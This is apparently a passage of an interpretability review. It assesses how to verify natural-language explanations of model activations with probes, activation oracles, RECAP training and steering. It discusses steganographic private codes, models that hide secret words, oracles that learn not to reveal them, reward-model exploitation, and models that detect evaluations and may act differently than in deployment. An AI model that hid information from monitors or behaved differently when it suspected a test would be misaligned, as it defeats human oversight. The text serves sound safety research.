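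For the same reason, putting a paraphrasing model between the verbalizer and the reconstructor during training would discourage codes based on style or word order, but not codes based on false names.

The tests could also miss a code that the verbalizer rarely uses. If 1% of explanations contained the code and lost their entire score when paraphrased, the average score would fall by only about 1%. A drop that small would be hard to notice, even if those explanations were the ones about deception.

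In the original study, summarising explanations reduced the FVE substantially, and so did removing contradictory claims to make them more coherent. These losses may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably point out that both rewrites remove information, so they do not treat the losses as clear evidence of steganography. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, so the loss from the coherence rewrite is what we would expect if some false claims helped the reconstruction, whether as a private code or as clues any reader could use.

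The flip test provides better evidence against codes in individual claims. A claim that serves as a code by itself must be grounded, but only about 2% of the specific claims in Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA were grounded, compared with at least 53% of the claims in slots with codes in his synthetic scenarios. Single-claim codes therefore seem rare in the Qwen NLA. The audit changed only one claim at a time, so it could still have missed a code repeated in several claims or spread thinly over many words.

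There is also direct evidence that an outside reader can extract much of what real explanations convey. The blind reader used by Lek and colleagues had never been trained with any of the NLAs, yet it answered most questions about the source texts correctly, which would not have been possible if the explanations were written mainly in private code. However, the experiment does not show how much of the reconstruction score depends on the information the blind reader used, and the same explanations might also contain signals that only their own reconstructor can decode.

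The evidence from Pythia-160M is less clear. In Dingeto's NLA for the ordinary version of this model, most of the grounded words were false, as in the synthetic stories. But he measured this only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer. Some of the false words may have been clues that any reader could use, so the result does not establish a private code as he defines it.

Repeating the reader replacement on a full-sized NLA would help settle the question. Researchers could save a copy of the reconstructor before joint training and use it as the second reader. This copy would be less adapted to the verbalizer's later style, so they would again need true claims as a control. Finding enough true claims could be difficult, because so few claims in the Qwen audit were grounded. Testing groups of related claims might provide more cases.

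If the claim "the model suspects a test" stayed grounded with such a reader, a private code would be a less likely explanation. But the claim could still be false, and both readers could have used it as a clue that the scenario was contrived. To tell whether the activation encodes the suspicion itself, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on how a reader responds to the explanation.

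## Checking a claim against evidence outside the score

The simplest outside check is to compare a claim with the text the model was processing. This can show that the claim is true of the input text, but not that the activation encodes it or that the model uses it. Denamganaï proves that when a conversation settles whether a claim is true, the activation can't contain more information about the claim than the conversation does, and the explanation can't contain more than the activation. Anyone who can check such a claim in the text could therefore have learned it there. The comparison is mainly useful for measuring a verbalizer's error rate.

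Researchers can check explanations a little further when they know a fact about a text that the text doesn't state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used blog posts by writers of known age, books of known date, and English essays by people with known native languages. They prompted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer these facts either from the text or from an NLA's explanations of Qwen's own activations. Qwen did better with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, so the explanations contained correct information that Qwen did not report when given only the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a sufficiently capable reader would not have needed Qwen's activations to infer these facts.

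Training that makes checkable claims more accurate may not improve other claims. Bazzani and Mossing ended training with 50 steps in which a language model judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but neither this training nor their other changes to the NLA made the explanations better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. When they used the judge throughout a long training run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

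Researchers can check a claim about what a model will write next by letting the model continue. Bai did this in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* with Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". A language model extracted predictions from the NLA's explanations of each prompt, leaving out any that just repeated the prompt. The finished stories were consistent with 60.8% of the predictions and inconsistent with the rest. A correct prediction doesn't show that the activation encoded a plan, since anyone might guess from the prompt that a story about a lighthouse will include a storm.

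### Claims that recur at neighbouring positions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim if it appears in the explanations of several nearby tokens. To test this rule, they ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final explanation had appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true of the input text, but this does not show that the rule works for claims about the model's thinking.

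A verbalizer may also make the same claim often, whether or not it is true. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check on this, using a set of fine-tuned models that were each associated with one word. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B described how each model's activations differed from those of the original. The word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models associated with some other word. Even if "book" appeared every time it belonged, seeing it would multiply the odds that it was right by only 2.5.

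Further mentions at neighbouring positions would add less evidence than the first, because the same verbalizer wrote them all and the activations come from the same text. It also helps to check whether similar claims recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted every mention of a foreign language in explanations from cases where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model switched to it, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency to mention foreign languages would not produce that pattern.

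A claim that appears only once can still be right, because how much recurrence to expect depends on the claim. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to models trained to keep a word secret, and the explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. But when a model had invented a fact, signs that it knew this were about equally likely at every position in the invented passage.

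### Sparse autoencoders and probes

To find out whether a claim is true of the activation, researchers can compare it with the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up just a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the directions, and nearly all the weights $a_i$ are zero for any one activation. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If an explanation mentions the Joseon dynasty and a feature labelled "Korean history" is active in the activation being explained, this is evidence that the activation encodes that subject. The evidence is independent of the reconstructor but relies on the label being right.

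Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features generally agreed strongly with explanations, even though many specific claims in the explanations were false. This can happen because features tend to be broader than claims. A "Korean history" feature fits the claim about the *Sillok*, but it would fit a claim about any other Korean chronicle equally well.

The lack of a matching sparse autoencoder feature is not much evidence against a claim either. In one exercise, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but no feature for the idea that connected them. The NLA explanations did mention that idea, reward-model bias, which was the right answer.

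A probe can test a more specific claim if researchers have activations for which they already know the answer. Dingeto knew the answers for his synthetic stories because a program had chosen the five facts in each one. He fitted a new probe for each kind of fact and used it to check explanations of 400 other stories. He flagged a claim if the probe predicted a different answer with more than 90% confidence.

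The explanations made 1,200 claims about names, places and objects, of which 733 were false. The probes flagged 27 claims as false, all correctly, but missed more than 96% of the false claims. This was mainly because the activations retained too little about some of these facts, so the probes' predictions were confident enough to check only 37% of the claims. The probes made no confident predictions about activities and endings, which is correct because the model had not reached that part of the story.

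A confident probe is evidence that the activation encodes information in a form a simple classifier can read. An undecided probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the activation might store it in a more complicated form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA may be able to read such information when a linear probe can't, but that a verbalizer may also infer things the activation does not encode. A linear probe has less capacity to do this.

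With the right labels, a probe can also provide evidence about what the model uses. Denamganaï gave two open models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then reran the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little about its influence.

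Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that the explanations' results on it stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe is some evidence against that, though he used different models and a different task. But his labels came from running the model without the hint, so the probe only extends those results to new cases.

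### Training a model to keep facts readable

Dingeto's remedy for forgetful activations is to change the target model itself. His method is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. While the model trains, small linear classifiers try to recover a chosen set of facts from its activations. Training adjusts the model and the classifiers together to minimise a combined loss:

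$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

The first term is the model's usual error in predicting text. The second is the error of the classifiers, which predict the correct answers $y$ from the activation $h$. The weight $w$ sets how much that error counts. To make the total small, the model has to keep the chosen facts where a linear classifier can find them. Dingeto fitted new probes to measure the result, because the original classifiers might have adapted to the model.

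In the synthetic stories, the new probes could read every name, place and object, and the share of claims they could check rose from 37% to 100%. They flagged no false claims, because an NLA trained on the new model made none about these facts. In the story about Mia, the new NLA got the forest and the compass right and no longer produced the private codes. It still gave the wrong ending, which the activation could not contain. The probability that the new model gave to the correct next token fell by only about 0.1% on average.

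Dingeto then tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, this time training the model to track which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text. He used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a new probe separated true claims about these words from false ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it. With RECAP, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false.

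The explanations improved less than the probes. With RECAP, about 44% of the words the NLA reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. More than half of its claims were therefore still false, although a probe could usually identify the false ones. Dingeto concludes that the probe is more reliable for these facts.

RECAP protects only the facts that researchers choose in advance. For other words, the AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. Choosing more facts can also make the model worse at predicting the next token. With 512 words, the average probability of the correct token fell by 13% to 18%. Researchers also have to apply the method throughout training. When Dingeto continued training without the extra classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

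Both of his target models were also very small, and it is unclear how the method would work on a large one. The classifiers need correct answers to learn from, which researchers lack for a claim such as "the model suspects a test".

RECAP also shows only what an activation stores, not what the model uses. Dingeto found that altering the activation barely changed his model's behaviour. He also found that someone could game the reconstruction score, which is another reason not to treat it as evidence that a claim is true.

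### Asking about one claim at a time

An activation oracle lets a researcher ask about a single claim without fitting a new probe for it. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" At an early layer, the oracle's own activation $r$ at each placeholder changes to include the activation $h$ from the target model:

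$$\tilde{r} = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The formula scales $h$ to the same length as $r$ before adding it, and $s$ controls its strength. The oracle then writes an answer. It learns to answer from about a million examples, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words around an activation.

An oracle is meant to report what the activation encodes. Unlike an NLA, it receives a question, and it can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle gave a confident but made-up reason about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about electronic locks.

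An oracle's own prompt can mislead it. Bai trained an oracle that judged a conversation likely to be an evaluation, citing "the structured format and specific layer mention". Both features came from the oracle's prompt, which contains the placeholders, rather than from the conversation. Oracles with broader training did not show this particular problem.

An oracle's confidence would be useful if it showed which of its answers to believe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether it does, using models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever naming it. They compared five confidence measures on four oracles, with 6,000 answers for each combination. The table shows three of the five measures.

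| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Ask 20 times and measure agreement | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between the two. The agreement figures use a default setting for how much the 20 answers vary, but five secret words with known answers were enough to find a better setting.

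The number an oracle writes down is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring a fixed list of answers works much better, partly because an oracle that writes freely often produces a generic word like "secret" or "password". An investigator looking for an unknown goal has no such list, but one who already has a claim from an NLA explanation can make a short one.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" to an oracle. It compares how strongly the oracle favours each word, then reverses their order in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last. Such precautions matter because some oracles answer "No" to almost everything, as Bauer and colleagues found. On one task, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but the relative strength of its "Yes" and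 "No" distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues recommend keeping a free-form answer only when repeated samples agree on it. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. Requiring at least 80% agreement among ten samples raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. This filter can't catch errors that an oracle makes consistently.

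Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found errors of this kind in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, expecting that this might make the oracles better at reading those models. In one set of tests, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word, and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. Probes could still detect the word inside these last oracles, which had apparently learned not to say it. So if an oracle doesn't mention a hidden goal, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

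### Answers that do not need the activation

An oracle or verbalizer can also be right without having learned anything about the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two earlier tools, neither of them an NLA, on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, one tool averaged 64% and the other 38%. Llama-3.1-8B also averaged 64% when given the original text and the question but no activations. For a second model, the text alone did better than either tool.

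Good results on such a benchmark therefore don't show that a tool has extracted anything beyond the input text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. When the model had the activations of every token, this method matched the better tool on most of the tasks.

The researchers then taught a target model facts about invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. The target learned the facts, but neither tool recovered any of them from its activations. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the verbalizer, it sometimes gave the invented answers while supposedly describing a target that had never encountered them.

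This is difficult for NLAs because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and contains nearly all the same knowledge. If an explanation correctly adds that King Jungjong came to the throne in 1506, the activation may have encoded the date, or the verbalizer may have supplied it from its own training. Checking the date in a history book would not show which happened. A probe might, because it has no stored knowledge of Korean history.

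The secret-word task shows that oracles can sometimes do more than recover the text. Torrielli and colleagues gave all 20 target models the same prompts, none of which contained the secret. An oracle that recovered only the prompt could have been right at most one time in twenty, and all four oracles did much better than that. But researchers had deliberately trained these secrets into the models, and a passing suspicion may be harder to read.

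Any tool that scores individual claims can use a similar control. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that turns each candidate phrase into a direction and measures how well it matches an activation. To check that the ranking depends on the activation, one can keep the same phrases and swap in a different activation. If a phrase such as "the model suspects a test" still ranks first, its score is weak evidence about the original activation.

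### Whether the test verified the claim or only proposed it

Suppose an NLA explanation mentions the Joseon dynasty, and a probe then confirms that the activation encodes it. The explanation only supplied the claim to test. The evidence for it comes from the probe, which would have given the same result if a researcher had guessed the dynasty or if the explanation had received a poor reconstruction score. The score was useful earlier, when it was used to train a verbalizer whose claims are worth checking.

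An explanation can propose a hypothesis worth checking. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led an oracle to the same idea. They also argue that an unprompted claim carries more weight than an answer to a leading question. That seems right, so the explanation was some evidence even before anyone checked it.

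The faulty training examples explain why the model answered in Russian, and they make it more plausible that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. But they would also have been in the data if the model had simply learned to switch languages without representing anything about the user. Outside evidence can therefore strongly support the general story while leaving the specific claim about the activation less certain.

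Researchers also need to choose carefully which claims to check. Someone who reads 500 explanations with ten claims each has 5,000 claims to choose from. If all of them were false and a check wrongly confirmed 1% of false claims, about 50 would pass. A researcher who reported only those would seem to have found striking agreement between two methods. To guard against this, researchers can choose a claim first and then test it on activations they didn't use to come up with it.

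## Changing the model or its input to test one claim

With an NLA, researchers can test whether a model uses the information in a claim. They edit the explanation, and the reconstructor turns the edited text into a change to the model's activation.

Suppose the verbalizer writes the explanation z for an activation h, and a researcher changes one claim in it to produce z′. The reconstructor converts both texts into vectors. The difference between them shows where the edit moves the reconstruction:

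$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$$

The researcher runs the target model on the same text again and adds this difference to the activation, at the layer and position it came from:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The added vector is α times as long as the activation, so α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then process the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as the edited claim predicts. Researchers call this method steering.

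Researchers could also replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, which is called patching, but this would discard everything the explanation left out. Steering keeps the original activation, and subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any error they share.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried steering on the carrot couplet, using their edit from "rabbit" to "mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

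Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that steering succeeded only about half the time. Some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Patching did not change the rhyme at all in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a claim, because the researcher may have changed the wrong layer or only one of several positions that hold the plan.

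The successes are better evidence, because an arbitrary disturbance would rarely produce the word "mouse". But the edited explanation used that word many times, so the vector may have made the model more likely to write it without changing any plan. The line about the ferocious mouse fits a changed plan fairly well, since the new word ends a sensible sentence. The line about the mouse in the house of a cat looks more like the vector just made the word more likely.

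### Choosing a control

A second experiment avoided this problem because the edit didn't mention the predicted answer. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. With that line, the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the code, and steered the model with the average difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, and it never gave a non-numeric answer.

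This result is fragile, because the share of even answers depended heavily on the size of the reward in the code and the experiment did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The random vector is also a limited control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which uses such vectors to check that an effect is not due to general disruption, notes that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any chosen direction. It is therefore unlikely to push the model towards any particular idea. A larger effect than the random vector's shows that the direction matters, but any mention of a penalty might have made the model more careful to follow the user's request. A better control would edit the explanation to penalize odd numbers, or long answers. If the original edit worked because it penalized even numbers specifically, neither of these edits should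 produce more odd numbers.

A mathematics example shows how much the control can matter. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* examines explanations of models that solve problems without writing out steps. One problem asked for the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma-3-27B answered 561. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which may be why Gemma gave that answer. When the experimenters changed this part of the explanation to describe powers of two and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered correctly.

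Vectors from edits to other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time, so the correction is weaker evidence than it looks that the explanation had found the mistake. The experimenters then took 65 wrong answers whose explanations seemed to contain a correctable error. Steering with the edit written for the problem corrected 11 of them, and steering with an edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. For these problems, a corrected answer is almost no evidence for the claim the researcher edited. In some cases, Gemma was apparently close enough to the right answer that many different disturbances could produce it.

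Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, edited explanations to change how often a model doubts its own reasoning. An NLA for Qwen3-1.7B explained activations at paragraph breaks in the model's written reasoning. The last part of each explanation predicts the coming text, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction either of doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that") or that the solution would continue. He steered the model once, at low strength, and counted how often the next paragraph opened with doubt.

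| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had its predicted effect where such an effect was possible. The opposite edit, which had similar wording and origin, served as a control. Low strength mattered because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

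### What a successful edit supports

The same table shows that steering can work even if the original activation did not contain the information in the edit. Before ordinary paragraphs, the model was rarely about to express self-doubt, but adding the vector for doubt often made it do so. Similarly, steering could change the ending from "rabbit" to "mouse" whether or not the model had already planned to write "rabbit". The reconstructor might produce much the same vector from two sentences a researcher made up, without any explanation of a real activation. Vitenko did not run that control but names it as the first task for future work.

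A researcher could test the original claim by steering with the same vector at positions where the explanations make the claim and where they do not. If the claim is true of the first group, removing the information should change the model's behaviour there and have little effect elsewhere. Vitenko's continuation edit comes close to this test, although behaviour that is already rare cannot become much rarer.

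The vector may also differ from what the English wording suggests. Vitenko wrote five paraphrases of the continuation edit, and the directions they produced were on average about 41° apart (a cosine of 0.754). When he averaged the two kinds of edit over 35 paragraph breaks that came just before doubt, the directions for doubt and continuation were almost perpendicular rather than opposite. Reversing the continuation direction nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs at the lowest strength, while the doubt direction had no clear effect at any strength. It is therefore better to use several wordings when testing a claim this way.

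Šekrst and Geld propose steering as a routine check on claims about what a state does. The researcher edits the claim and marks it as unverified if the reconstruction does not change. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behaviour with a prediction based on the claim. The procedure is sensible, but many claims may fail at the first step, since only about 2% of the specific claims in Dingeto's audit noticeably affected the score.

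Even a claim that passes both steps has only limited support. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activation produces refusals, then the change affects refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the change will work on new kinds of prompts.

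### Changing the input instead

Researchers can avoid the reconstructor by changing the text that the model reads. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English speaker in Russian, the word "vodka" in the user's message might have prompted the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This fits the explanations, which had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared.

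The tests of whether a hint had caused an answer also relied on changing the input. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. They needed this second run because an explanation that mentioned the square could describe the text accurately but still be wrong about what caused the mistake.

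Researchers rarely have a known answer for a claim about influence. The second run gives them one, but the explanations may not reveal it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate finding that NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A claim about belief is harder to check, because running the model again can't show whether it suspected a test the first time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion, and checked whether the explanations changed too.

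For each transcript, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude Opus 4.6's response, and another model graded each explanation for awareness of being evaluated. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation received a positive grade. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

Anthropic first compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic reports a figure of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

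Next, they steered the model with vectors made from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness increased the share of transcripts counted as aware, and steering away reduced it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. The share of aware transcripts fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

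The three results agree, and they would be surprising if the explanations had nothing to do with the model's state. The percentages mean less, because a transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 explanations gets a positive grade. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of a positive grade, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

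### Suspicion or artificiality

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but object that nothing here shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way to the same changes.

Details of the experiment support this objection. Some explanations that counted as aware only described a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A person can recognise an exam question in a textbook without believing they are sitting the exam. In the sample of real coding sessions, two of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can therefore also be triggered by discussion of testing.

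The steering result is a partial answer because the two prompts used to make the vectors differed in whether they announced a test, not in how artificial they were. But a vector made this way may encode the topic of testing as well as the belief. If researchers add that topic to the activations and the verbalizer then mentions tests, they have mainly shown that the verbalizer can read what they added.

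To separate these possibilities, researchers need prompts on which the rival descriptions make different predictions. Three kinds would be enough:

| Prompt | Suspicion of a test | Artificiality | Testing as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for comments on a contrived plot | Low | High | Low |
| An ordinary request, with a credible notice that it is part of a test | High | Low | High |
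| An engineer asks for help with designing an evaluation | Low | Low | High |

A measure of suspicion should be high only for the second prompt. Researchers could then steer with edited explanations of the blackmail scenario. One edit would still call the scenario contrived but say it is part of a novel rather than a test. Another would still say it is a test but call the scenario realistic. If suspicion of a test stops the model from blackmailing the engineer, the first edit should make blackmail more common and the second should not. Researchers would also need unrelated edits as controls, as the mathematics problems showed.

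Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet can tell them apart, but looking at them or weighing them can't. Even the right contrast might not distinguish a belief from a habit of behaving carefully whenever there are signs of a test. That difference may not matter much for a safety investigation, since either would make the model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

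### Earlier causal tests

Researchers had tested descriptions of neurons by intervention before NLAs existed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used a method called an interchange intervention. Suppose a description claims that a neuron represents years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The experimenter runs this prompt again but sets the neuron to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should now be 2001. For a neuron a, a base prompt b and a source prompt s, the prediction is:

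$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

The left side is the model's answer to b with the neuron's value taken from s, and the right side is its ordinary answer to s.

The experimenters applied this test to groups of neurons that GPT-4 had described as representing numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, changing these neurons had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. Only the neurons described as representing numbers had a larger effect. Neurons chosen because their firing matched the relevant words had much larger effects, so the test could detect causally important neurons. No single neuron was enough to change the model's answer on any task.

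This test needs no reconstructor, because the inserted value comes from the model's own processing of another prompt. A researcher could test NLA claims in the same way, by moving a whole activation from one text to another. But an activation also carries the topic, the tone and much else, so moving it may change many things at once. Using pairs of texts that differ in a single fact, such as who lent the book to whom, would reduce this problem. Steering with an edited explanation aims to change only one claim, but it depends on the reconstructor.

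Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an entire hypothesis about how a model produces some behaviour. The hypothesis specifies which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries. The experimenter replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement should make no difference. For example, if the hypothesis is that a model chooses its rhyme at the line break, the activation at the line break can come from any other couplet with the same planned rhyme. The test measures how much of the original behaviour remains after all the replacements.

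This test is demanding because it also checks the claim that everything else is irrelevant. But it again gives one score for several claims together, so a poor score does not show which of them is wrong. Experimenters can narrow this down by making the replacements one part at a time, much as they can edit the claims in an explanation separately.

### When several explanations pass

Even a perfect result on a causal test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list and test the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, then whether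 only the second is, and accept either.

They tested the network in two ways. In the first, they looked for parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly without the rest, and then for ways to interpret each part as a series of logical steps. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions always gave the result the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

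As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

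Causal tests can still support a single claim if every explanation that passes them contains it, even though the tests cannot choose between those explanations. In the evaluation experiments, the suspicion and artificiality explanations both imply that an internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, so the evidence supports that claim. Only the suspicion explanation implies that the model believes it is in a test, so that claim needs evidence that artificiality cannot explain.
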